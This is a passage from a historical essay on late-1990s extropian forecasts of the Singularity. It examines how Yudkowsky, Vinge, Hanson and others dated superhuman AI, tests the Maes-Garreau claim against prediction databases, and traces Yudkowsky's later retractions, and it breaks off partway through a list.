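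A date could also change as list members repeated it. Rafal Smigrodzki had thought that Yudkowsky predicted 2006, and he searched the archive after Yudkowsky corrected him. In *When Singularity?*, Smigrodzki (2002) reported that in January 2001 Yudkowsky had put the Singularity "between 2008 and 2025". Yudkowsky had actually written that month that his date had moved from 2025 to 2008, so Smigrodzki had probably mistaken an old date and its replacement for the two ends of a range. Yudkowsky did not remember the prediction and accepted Smigrodzki's account.

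No poll of the list members' dates is known. Yudkowsky drafted a poll for the list in January 1997, but it was about their goals. The nearest substitute came ten years later, when the futurist Bruce Klein asked his contacts online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He received 888 answers, and according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, about half were for dates before 2050. The survey can't show what extropians believed in 1996, because Klein described his respondents only as "friends" and Clemmensen's deadline had already passed by 2007. But a futurist's friends are likely to be more interested in AI than most people, and about half of them expected to wait at least another forty years.

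## What objections did the dates meet at the time?

Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one claim, so in 1998 he organised a discussion of Vinge's version alone. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate ran on the extropians list for two weeks from 6 September. Hanson had also invited Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, Clemmensen, Leitl and the sceptic Nick Szabo, but none of them was among the thirteen. Yudkowsky was therefore the only commenter who had named a year before 2010.

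The commenters said little about particular years, though several critics questioned when superhuman intelligence would arrive or how fast the world would change once it had. The critics mostly objected to Vinge's claim that nobody could know what would follow its arrival. Most people he had talked to before this discussion had instead doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's.

### The trends behind the dates

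Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen, distrusted the habit of extrapolating whatever was growing fastest. People had done this with population, then energy use, then space travel, each time seeing all of history as preparation for that one explosion. Now they were doing it with computer memory and speed. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

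Vinge agreed that people behave this way, but thought computing was a special case because powerful computers are plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. That connection is a good reason to measure computing power rather than, say, energy use, but not to expect the growth to continue for the 25 years required by Yudkowsky's calculation of a 2021 date.

Chislenko also doubted that hardware would be enough. If programmers could already model a small insect, he wrote, a million times the memory and speed would give them only a lot of very fast insects. He argued that better minds would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or wait for to evolve automatically.

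Anders Sandberg suggested that a delay in one technology could postpone the forecast event by much longer than the delay itself. Moore's law seemed to require nanometre-scale components by about 2020. If they were not ready until 2030, the industry might in the meantime write more efficient software or turn to large numbers of parallel processors, and by 2030 it might no longer be following the old trend.

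Vinge himself suggested that the Singularity might never come, because software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware. He called this idea "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" in 1998 and repeated it in his 2005 talk. He did not claim that it was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

He took the possibility seriously all the same. On 15 September he ranked the scenarios he thought most likely, in a message included in a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He ranked a very sudden Singularity arising from networks of many small processors first, and no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, second. He gave no percentages, but anyone who later quoted his window of 2005 to 2030 should have mentioned that his second most likely scenario was no Singularity.

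He also suggested how to tell the two apart. If the builders of large systems kept to conventional software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, so that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described the way people describe animals, the Singularity was probably on its way.

Damien Broderick was one of two people who offered later dates. He wrote in his comment that the Singularity would not come within the next decade, because the curve steepens only later. He reported that a number of scientists expected it around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. He was reading the same kind of curve differently from the people he disagreed with, so his objection was not an independent check on the trend.

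Hanson (1998) gave a much later date in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June. He argued that the world economy can grow in two ways. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest. In the fast mode, the only limit is how much wealth the world has to invest. Historical trends suggested a change to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half, or about 2150. Hanson allowed that a new technology might bring the change sooner if it greatly raised the return on investment. He therefore didn't rule out a Singularity by 2030, but his reading of economic history gave no reason to expect one.

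### Growth without faster processors

When the open debate began, Hanson said that timing was the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI may appear and transform the world if our descendants have a billion years to work on it. But Vinge expected the AI within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

Vinge had defended the speed of the transformation by analogy. Natural selection tests ideas by trying them out in the world. Humans can try them out in their heads, which is thousands of times faster, and computers would soon run the same sort of simulation faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he saw two problems if economic growth was the measure of progress:

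- Growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed throughout.
- Computers had become enormously faster over the last century, and growth had hardly risen.

Hanson had argued in his comment that faster or cleverer thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, so a one-time gain in speed produces a one-time jump in output but need not make growth any faster afterwards. He also pointed out that average IQ scores had risen a great deal during the century, but steadily, with no sign that earlier gains were speeding up later ones.

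Finney replied the same evening that computers presumably have to pass a threshold before they help much. Primitive simulation tools make little difference, he argued, and the world's computers might still be too weak to contribute much. But within a few decades they would have more processing power than all human brains together. If programmers could also give them problem-solving methods as good as ours, problem-solving ability might rise thousands and then millions of times. Yudkowsky argued more bluntly the next day that making computers faster makes no difference while they aren't intelligent, but will once they are.

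Hanson replied to Finney that even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double every two years, which was too slow for what Vinge predicted. That would be about seven times as fast as the present economy, which Hanson later said doubles every fifteen years. Such growth would be extraordinary, but it would not transform the economy in a few months. Yudkowsky expected faster change because he thought intelligent machines would speed up the growth of computing itself.

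Neither of Hanson's two facts settles the matter. The first shows that growth can accelerate without faster processors, but faster processors could still have an effect. The second is consistent both with speed never mattering and with speed mattering only above a threshold.

Simple arithmetic shows why a threshold is plausible. Suppose machines do some share of the work of research, people do the rest, and the machines become a thousand times faster:

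| Share of the work done by machines | How much faster research goes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |

If machines did only 10% of the work, a century of faster computers would barely raise economic growth. Nearly all the gain comes as machines take over the last tenth of the work, so flat growth in 1998 was weak evidence against rapid growth later.

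Useful evidence in 1998 would have been the share of design work done by machines and how fast it was rising. Damien Sullivan wanted something close to this. He hoped to compare the thought an Intel engineer can put into designing a chip with the power of the engineer's computers, but didn't know how. Time records from a series of chip projects would have been a practical substitute. If simulators and layout programs had taken over half the work in 1978 and nine-tenths in 1998, believers in a threshold could have argued that it was near. If the share had stayed level because the remaining design problems grew harder as the tools improved, as Hanson thought, early dates would have looked much less plausible. But records of past projects could not have shown whether machines would ever take over the final tenth.

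The threshold reply therefore leaves open the possibility of very fast growth but doesn't support any date. Anyone who argues that the past is no guide because machines had not yet crossed the threshold needs another way to estimate when they will.

Hanson did not deny that growth could accelerate. Later that month, in a message on what he called the "trendline argument", he gave the case from long-run trends "substantial credence", though he said it left a lot of uncertainty. He suggested that growth is limited by how fast the number of workers can rise, and that uploads or AIs would remove that limit. By 1 October he had a model of an economy in which machines replace human labour. According to the abstract that Yudkowsky quoted, growth rates in it could easily be ten or more times higher. In economic terms, the threshold is then the point at which machines start to replace workers instead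 of assisting them.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argued that human-level machine intelligence could produce a singularity. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimated that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times if the next transition resembled the last two. He gave the new doubling time as a week to a month, although dividing the existing fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. He was still estimating how much growth would speed up, which is a separate question from when the change would happen.

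### What counts as an analysis of timing?

Hanson opened the debate with a message, *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), in which he asked people to make their claims clear and to offer evidence and analysis instead of declaring beliefs. Yudkowsky tried hardest to do this. That evening he announced *Singularity Analysis*, a long web page subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", and posted extracts to the list.

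*Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes how a seed AI's development would depend on its intelligence, its raw computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can rewrite its code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. Each gain either produces enough further improvement to keep the process going or it doesn't, so Yudkowsky expected long stalls and sudden leaps, with little steady progress. He expected the main stall to come before the AI understood its own architecture, after which it would quickly surpass human intelligence. If power and efficiency balanced badly, it might stay at the human level for years, but he thought ten years was the upper limit.

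Hanson asked what these conclusions were based on, if not analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He argued that analogies were no use because nothing in nature improves itself the way a seed AI would.

Yudkowsky and Hanson then disagreed about how AI research makes progress, which affects both when the first AI arrives and what it does next. Yudkowsky saw a few great insights among many failures. Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, Yudkowsky could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Since this was clearly false, he argued, most of the knowledge must consist of small insights that take years to accumulate. Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, had concluded that researchers had found most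 of the big gains and now needed to collect many small pieces of knowledge, which was the purpose of his later project, Cyc.

Yudkowsky wrote at least the start of the page, summarising five AI systems in a sentence each. He said Lenat was wrong because Cyc had failed all its major goals. He also compared AI to general relativity, whose central idea fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. The comparison also supports Hanson's position. If an idea is useless without years of background knowledge, having the idea is only a small part of the work, and a forecaster has to allow time for the rest. Cyc's failure showed that one way of collecting small pieces of knowledge didn't work, but not that a few big insights would be enough.

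On 17 September Hanson asked Yudkowsky which other examples of growing intelligence he would accept as relevant, and offered ten kinds, from the evolution of life to computer learning programs. He also asked what evidence could support the theory if none were relevant. Yudkowsky answered that none were. He said his theory was advanced enough to disprove other people's claims but not to prove his own, and that he saw nothing wrong with that. He listed eight possibilities that arguments for a Singularity might assume, such as coding an AI or connecting brains to computers, without specifying when any of them might happen.

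The next day Hanson objected that "a billion times human power" meant little, because machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring such an intelligence by the income it could earn and using economic growth rates to say when things would happen, though he would accept substitutes. He also wanted exact definitions of "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". Finally, he asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, he could find no coherent analysis that had passed an editor.

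Hanson looked for an analysis of timing on Yudkowsky's web pages, and the closest thing he could find was the halving series in *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky dismissed the series as only an illustration, and Hanson replied that it was still by far the most technical argument there. Hanson did not accept the post about seed AI as a persuasive technical analysis, and asked whether anyone but its author did. Yudkowsky answered that economists' equations had never predicted the course of the human race. He said he could draw a graph from EURISKO's runs and past trends in computing, but it would be a "statistical lie", and he would not use mathematics that his rough models did not justify.

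Yudkowsky was right that a precise curve would have been misleading, but Hanson had not asked for one, and rough models can produce rough dates. Yudkowsky could have said how long he thought each stall might last, why, and what result would change his mind. He was willing to give figures based on his own confidence. He thought he would need five years with a Manhattan Project behind him, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. In his original comment he had called Vinge's window "exactly my own guess". None of these numbers follows from his account of the seed AI.

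Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen, sided with Hanson. McCluskey doubted that more than half a dozen people fit Yudkowsky's description of the experts who agreed with him, and thought it quite possible that none of them had heard an informed objection. He also thought Yudkowsky had not understood the request, because Yudkowsky had said only what his analysis did not contain.

Hanson had no more success with Vinge. He had told Yudkowsky that he would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not backed up his vision with a coherent analysis. Hanson gave up after Vinge's message of mid-September, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come but would not elaborate on or defend them. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had explained in 1993 that he was extrapolating from hardware, and he had just proposed signs by which people could check his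 expectations. But he had not shown how the signs or the hardware led to 2005 or 2030.

Yudkowsky eventually moved towards Hanson's position. In his 2013 report, he proposed that each side write down formal curves for the return on investment in intelligence and say which possible curves the historical record had already ruled out, which is close to what Hanson had wanted fifteen years earlier.

### Probabilities for the next century

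Hanson had already argued with Clemmensen and Leitl that July about whether anyone could put useful probabilities on a future that included superintelligence. He asked them to imagine an ancestor in 1898 assigning probabilities to events in the distant future. People in 1998 knew more, he reasoned, so their probabilities would differ and should be better on average. He thought knowledge improved gradually, and he saw no date beyond which it suddenly became useless.

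Clemmensen replied that he and Leitl thought it essentially impossible to choose among the physically possible futures after a superintelligence, so they used a uniform distribution, which gives each future the same probability. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Expansion into space gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is staying at home, but two thirds if peaceful and violent expansion are counted separately. Using a uniform distribution therefore requires first deciding which differences matter, and that takes some of the knowledge Clemmensen said nobody had.

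Clemmensen was far more confident about the event itself. He told Hanson that the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity was highly probable. Someone can consistently be sure that a superintelligence is coming and have no idea what it will do. But the date depends on the earlier work of human programmers and engineers, which ordinary knowledge helps to predict, so Clemmensen's doubts about the world after the Singularity did not excuse him from estimating how long that work would take.

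Bryan Moss said that month that he saw no evidence of a coming surge. In response, Clemmensen pointed to Moore's law, which he expected to bring another millionfold increase in twenty years. That would require doubling every year, whereas the usual doubling time of eighteen months gives an increase of about ten thousandfold.

### How fast would things change after human-level AI?

Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, but he questioned whether superintelligence would quickly follow. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, and have not used it to make people much cleverer. An AI might think faster than one scientist, but a community of scientists can divide up the work. Without better ideas about intelligence, he argued, speed would not help much, and great improvements might take years, decades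 or even centuries.

Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human, because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed and accuracy and could read and rewrite its own program. Human scientists can't do that to their brains. This is a real difference, but an AI's access to its code doesn't mean it would know how to improve it. Yudkowsky conceded that since all humans operate at about the same level, there might be some universal obstacle at that level, and that a person guessing where AIs would get stuck "could do worse" than to guess it.

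Max More also argued that a superintelligence would need money and would have to work with companies and people who moved at their own pace. He thought factories and experiments would hold it back unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics had arrived first. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still thought the change would be extremely fast, though he hoped it would be slow because that would be much safer.

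Sullivan went further and suggested that much of the Singularity had already happened. He argued that no single person understands a Boeing 747, so the company that builds it is in a sense already superhuman. He thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives but might only make organisations more efficient, and an economist might notice only a modest rise in national output. When Hanson raised the halving series, Sullivan made much the same point about design tools as Kitchen had in 1996, and saw no reason why adding AI should make growth explosive instead of exponential.

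More and Sullivan disputed how fast change would come after human-level AI, as did Hanson with his two facts about growth. A reader could accept these objections and still expect human-level AI by 2008. Others disputed the dates themselves. Chislenko and Sandberg doubted the trends, Broderick expected a later decade, and Vinge suggested that software might never catch up. Hanson also disputed the dates, with his figure of a century and a half, his view that AI advances by many small insights, and his complaint that nobody had derived the dates from anything.

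How quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence still matters to anyone who, like Yudkowsky, treats human-level AI and the Singularity as almost the same event. If More was right that this step could take decades, even a human-level AI finished in 2008 might not have led to superintelligence before 2030.

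## Did the forecasters choose dates they hoped to live to see?

Forecasters probably didn't base their dates on the hope of living to see them, at least for dates before 2010. Many people have suspected that forecasters of the Singularity were predicting their own rescue from death. This suspicion is known as the Maes-Garreau claim, which holds that people predict a technology they wish for will arrive just before the end of their expected lifetime. But Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979, could expect to live until about 2060, so he could have predicted a Singularity much later than 2008 and still expected to see it.

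### Where the claim came from

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by uploading their minds. They thought the first superhuman AI would work out how, so they only had to survive until someone built one. Their predicted dates seemed to fall just before they could expect to die. Maes gave a talk on the subject in Linz, Austria, in 1993, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and compared each person's date with the year that person would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, the years matched for all of them.

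Maes's observation would be strong evidence if anyone could check it, but she did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can now say how many people she included or how close a match had to be. Kevin Kelly quoted Brooks's account in his 2007 essay *The Maes-Garreau Point* and turned her observation into a general law. The name also refers to Joel Garreau, a journalist who thought people tend to place any technology that seems achievable within reach of their own lifespan.

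Kelly's Maes-Garreau Point is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He set it one year short of the person's life expectancy. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

Kelly's law is much weaker than the pattern Maes reported. If a thirty-year-old expects to live to eighty, any date in the next 49 years fits Kelly's law, but only a date about forty years ahead fits Maes's pattern. Kelly's own count hardly supported even the weaker version. He and a researcher collected all the predictions of the Singularity they could find. Even assuming that everyone would live to 100, the date fell before the predictor's death in only half the cases, rather than in "most" of them.

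### Kelly's list

Kelly's list gives 2001 for Nick Hogard, 2004 for Nick Bostrom and 2005 for Yudkowsky. All three years had passed when he published it. The entries for Bostrom and Yudkowsky are misleading, and the entry for Hogard is hard to check because Kelly gave no references.

Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He suggested that by 2004 to 2008 researchers might know enough to simulate the brain's cortex efficiently, which would be necessary to run human-level AI on the least powerful hardware he considered. Kelly's date of 2004 may come from that estimate, but it was the optimistic end of a range for one step in Bostrom's argument. Yudkowsky's date of 2005 was also the early end of a range, which ran to 2020.

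Members of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky helped to found, noticed these problems. One member called the data "just terrible quality" and said the entry for every person he knew on the list was misleading. Marvin Minsky appeared under 2070, although he had also given an estimate of 5 to 500 years. If Kelly had treated Minsky as he treated Bostrom and Yudkowsky, he would have used the five-year figure. Robin Hanson's name was misspelled, and the critic thought the date listed for him was grossly unrepresentative of Hanson's writing.

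The list gave 2045 for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the year he expected the total power of computers to reach a level he called the Singularity. The more relevant date for Kelly's claim is the 2030s, when Kurzweil expected brain emulation and life extension, the technologies that might keep him alive. Using the earlier date helps the claim, because Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045 but in his eighties for most of the 2030s.

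The same critic complained that the list left out people who expected superintelligence only long after their own deaths, among them Stephen Hawking, Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter. He suspected Kelly had missed anyone who did not use the word "Singularity". He also pointed out that people who think the event is more than a century away have less reason to mention it.

These omissions weaken Kelly's law more than the wrong dates do. Changing Yudkowsky's date from 2005 to 2020 raises his age at the Singularity from 26 to 41, which is still well within his lifetime. But each missing person who expected to die before the Singularity would have further lowered the share of forecasters who expected to live to see it, which Kelly put at half.

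### A test on a larger database

The Singularity Institute later paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used these predictions to test the Maes-Garreau claim and a rival idea, that forecasters always put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away.

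Stuart Armstrong first had to reduce each prediction to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down, which would turn Yudkowsky's 2005 to 2020 into 2012 and Vinge's 2005 to 2030 into 2017. This loses a lot of information, but it does not systematically favour early dates as Kelly's method did. The database also included people who did not expect to live to see AI. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong noted that one entry was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

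Kaj Sotala then compared the predicted dates with the predictors' expected deaths. In an early version, he assumed that everyone would live to eighty, or to their current age if they were already older, and kept only the earliest prediction from each person. This left 37 predictions, and Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, reported that only six of them, or 16%, were within five years of the expected death. The 37 results divide up as follows:

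| When AI was due to arrive | Predictions |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before the predictor's expected death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 1 to 10 years before | 7 |
| The same year, or up to 10 years after | 7 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

The published paper had 55 predictions for which it estimated the forecaster's lifespan, and 12 of them, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support the claim. If predictions were spread evenly over sixty years, the eleven-year window they used would include 18% by chance.

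Still, 14 of the 37 predictions in the table fall within ten years of the forecaster's expected death, twice as many as in the decades on either side combined. Armstrong conceded that people of about fifty might be slightly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but he thought the effect was very weak.

The rival idea, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, could produce this bunching on its own. In the full database, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Someone between 55 and 64 who expects to live to eighty has 16 to 25 years left, so a standard forecast of "about twenty years" will fall near their expected death whether or not they are thinking about it. The two ideas differ only for forecasters of other ages. If forecasters choose dates they can just live to see, a thirty-year-old should put AI about fifty years away and a sixty-year-old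 about twenty, whereas under the rival idea both should say twenty.

AI Impacts (2015) published an edited version of the database, which can be used to test this. If everyone predicted AI for the year of their own eightieth birthday, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait would be −1. *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, so older people expected AI only very slightly sooner than younger ones. The rule doesn't describe the group as a whole, but some of the predictors may still have followed it, because a few very distant dates can hide a pattern in such a small collection.

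The paper made a serious mistake in reporting that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but it was taken to show whether the person was an expert, so Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title.

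The lifetime test did not use that column. The clustering also remained when Armstrong regrouped the predictions for Grace. Overall, 36% of the predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, a slightly wider range than before. The share was 54% among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but people who think about this subject a great deal seem more likely than others to predict a date about twenty years away.

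### The extropians' dates

To fit Maes's pattern, Yudkowsky would have had to put the Singularity around 2049, when he turns seventy. His actual dates were 2025 and 2008, when he would turn 46 and 29. Even in 2021, the year people usually quote, he would turn only 42. All of these dates fit Kelly's law, but so would any date up to 2058 if he expected to live to eighty, so the fit is almost no evidence of why he chose them.

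The Maes-Garreau claim is about people whose hopes distort what they believe will happen, but Yudkowsky openly set his 2010 target as a deadline. One could still argue that eighty is the wrong lifespan to use for him, since he feared a nanotechnological war before 2015. That fear implied a far shorter life expectancy than an insurer would have estimated, and his target did fall just before 2015.

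Clemmensen's date of 2006 was not near the end of his expected lifetime either. It came two years before his youngest daughter was due to start college and about nine years before he planned to retire.

Vinge fits the pattern best. He was born in 1944, so his window of 2005 to 2030 ran from his early sixties to his mid-eighties. But Kelly's law is about favourable predictions, and Vinge was uneasy about the event. The hardware estimates he relied on already explain his window, so his age adds little to the explanation.

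Other members of the list gave dates they had little or no chance of living to see. Hanson estimated about 2150, based on his reading of economic history. Many extropians had also signed up for cryonics, and someone who expects to be revived would like the Singularity to come soon but does not need it to come before they die.

The clearest sign of a personal interest in the date comes from a reader of the forecasts, Jim Fehlinger. Yudkowsky's web pages had struck him because they suggested that all this might happen within reach of his own lifetime, "with a bit of luck". In the January 2001 message that Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, Fehlinger worked out that he would be 83 in 2035. He called that "a stretch", although he was in reasonably good shape apart from a touch of arthritis. He would be 73 in 2025, which he called "a more comfortable target, for this baby boomer", and only 56 in 2008.

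Fehlinger obviously welcomed each earlier date, but he had not chosen any of them. He asked Yudkowsky what 2008 was based on, and thought that even if a radically new kind of hardware looked promising by then, reliable and affordable products would take longer. His wish to live to see the Singularity affected how much he cared about a forecast, but apparently did not determine whether he believed it.

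### Wishes and selection

People who dismiss the early dates as wishful thinking often confuse the forecasters' wish to survive with their wish to matter and with other people's tendency to repeat the most striking dates, though each would leave different evidence.

If forecasters chose dates they hoped to live to see, older people should have predicted shorter waits, but the database shows almost no such tendency. That evidence is about human-level AI, though. AI Impacts pointed out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from dying, while uploading or the Singularity might, so the claim could still hold for predictions of those events. This is a fair point about the extropians, many of whom wanted to escape death that way. It is weaker for people like Yudkowsky, who expected the Singularity to follow AI so quickly that their dates for the two were nearly the same. The only evidence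 about uploading itself is Maes's data, which has been lost.

Even a clear match between the predicted dates and the forecasters' lifetimes would not prove wishful thinking. Kelly himself suggested that forecasters cannot picture the world after their own deaths, so they set their predictions in the part of the future they can imagine. They might do this even if they had no desire to live forever.

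Forecasters who wish to matter should choose dates early enough in their working lives for them to take part. This motive fits Yudkowsky much better, since he believed his work would make AI arrive about twelve years sooner. But he had named 2008 before he thought he knew how to build an AI. Belief in his own importance may have made the early date attractive, or the early date may have made his work seem important, since someone who sincerely expects the Singularity in ten years has good reason to drop everything else and work on it.

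Armstrong and Sotala offered a more cynical version of this explanation as the usual account of why AI always seems to be about twenty years away. In this version, forecasters get credit for working on something important and retire before anyone can show that they were wrong. Neither Yudkowsky nor Clemmensen fits this account, since they named years only about a decade ahead. The clustering in the database is consistent with the cynical account, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes the evidence for a tendency to predict AI in about twenty years as only "weak", and gives little evidence that a bias causes it.

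AGI researchers also gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, by about two decades at the median. They may want their own work to succeed soon, but AI Impacts, in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, preferred the simpler explanation that people who already expect quick progress are more likely to enter the field. It also acknowledged that AGI researchers might know more. The singularitarians were an extreme case of this kind of self-selected group.

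The best evidence is for selection by other people, because their mistakes are visible. Kelly took the early end of Yudkowsky's range, and apparently of one of Bostrom's. The larger database had a similar fault. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. AI Impacts noted in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that the database recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and ignored Kapor's "no". Omitting the negative answers makes forecasters as a group seem to expect AI sooner than they do.

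People also choose whether to offer a forecast, as the extropians' archive suggests, and an event expected in ten years seems more worth discussing than one expected in a hundred. To estimate the effect of this self-selection, AI Impacts compared predictions that people volunteered with answers to surveys, where even people with unremarkable opinions have a reason to reply. The median dates from the surveys were zero to twenty years later, but the comparison was rough and did not control for most other differences between the groups.

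A bias of that size could make a group's forecasts look about a decade too early, but it would not move them from 2040 to 2008. It also doesn't affect what a particular forecaster believed. Yudkowsky and Clemmensen both gave their dates in their own words, years before anyone put them on a list.

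## How did the authors later judge their dates?

Yudkowsky seems to be the only early forecaster who explained at length why his dates were wrong. He did this gradually between 2006 and 2021, and for part of that time he was more concerned with another mistake, his early belief that a superintelligence was bound to turn out well. Clemmensen called his date arbitrary four years before it arrived, and Vinge still stood by his in 2010.

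### What Yudkowsky took back

On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." This disclaimer covers nearly all his early dates, including 2021, 2025, 2008 and the 2010 target. His prediction that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020 dates from January 2002, a few weeks after the cutoff.

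With a disclaimer like this, a writer withdraws good opinions along with bad ones and gives no reasons. Yudkowsky gave a reason in May 2006 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. When Bob Seidensticker asked what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believed, Yudkowsky replied that it would be easier to build an AI than to get people to stop predicting when AI would arrive.

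He then described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting congress about events in 1983. One group rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other rated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although the chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of either one.

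Yudkowsky thought Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* contained far too many specific details to be true. A forecast that AI will arrive is more likely to be right than a forecast that it will arrive because researchers have worked out how the brain produces intelligence. He conceded that one could make the same objection to a detailed physics textbook, so a proper critic would have to show that a particular detail was wrong.

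He included himself in the criticism. He had learned of this research only in 2003, and then, he wrote, "I had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over." This retraction also covers the prediction of January 2002, and it is more useful than the disclaimer because it identifies a fault in his method.

The fault applies to some of Yudkowsky's early claims more than others. His case for finishing an AI by 2010 depended on five separate steps. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. In the same message, he quoted the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's rule that a story can be no more probable than its weakest link. The weakest link in the 2010 plan was the war he expected to follow nanotechnology, which he admitted he found hard to picture.

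The range of 2005 to 2020 included no route to the Singularity, so it had no surplus details to remove. The fallacy could still have affected it indirectly. By 2001 Yudkowsky thought he had a workable design for an AI, and a person with a vivid plan easily forgets how many things have to go right. But the fallacy only explains overconfidence in a story, not why the dates were too early, since a story about AI arriving late can also have too many details.

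### The mistake about safety

In the autumn of 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his younger self. In one, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising that building it would have been fatal (Yudkowsky, 2008). He had known that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but had believed that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong.

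By then he had already accepted that someone would have to work on "Friendly AI", his term for AI designed to reliably act well towards people. But he hadn't felt that he could fail at it. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. After 2002 he decided that he must not go ahead until he knew it was safe, which meant admitting he was not ready to write any code.

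He doesn't discuss 2005, 2008 or 2010 in the essay, and none of these admissions retracts a date. He could have made every one of them even if AI had been easy to build by 2008, and they would have been more urgent in that case.

Yudkowsky's change of mind, however, removed his reason for the target dates. In 2000 he had wanted to finish by 2010 because he thought superintelligence was safer than nanotechnology and had to come first. In 2008 he rejected the "careful arguments" he had constructed for going ahead at full speed. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that a team that insisted on solving the safety problem first would probably lose the race to one that didn't. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could see what the problem required without first turning away from "your rivals and the ticking clock". He therefore gave up the targets for a reason unrelated to how long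 an AI would take to build.

### Three things a forecaster would need to know

Yudkowsky addressed the dates in his 2021 dialogue on biology-inspired timelines, which opens with a version of himself arguing with an imaginary Hans Moravec from 1988. This Moravec estimates that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, predicts that supercomputers will match it by about 2010, and concludes that "strong AI", meaning AI with human abilities, will arrive around then.

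Moravec was right that the hardware would be ready, but strong AI did not arrive with it. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations per second in 2008, though they probably did so several years earlier. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) remarked that computing had already entered the petaflops range (10¹⁵ operations per second), a hundred times Moravec's figure.

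In the dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that the date of AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available at each time;
- how quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms;
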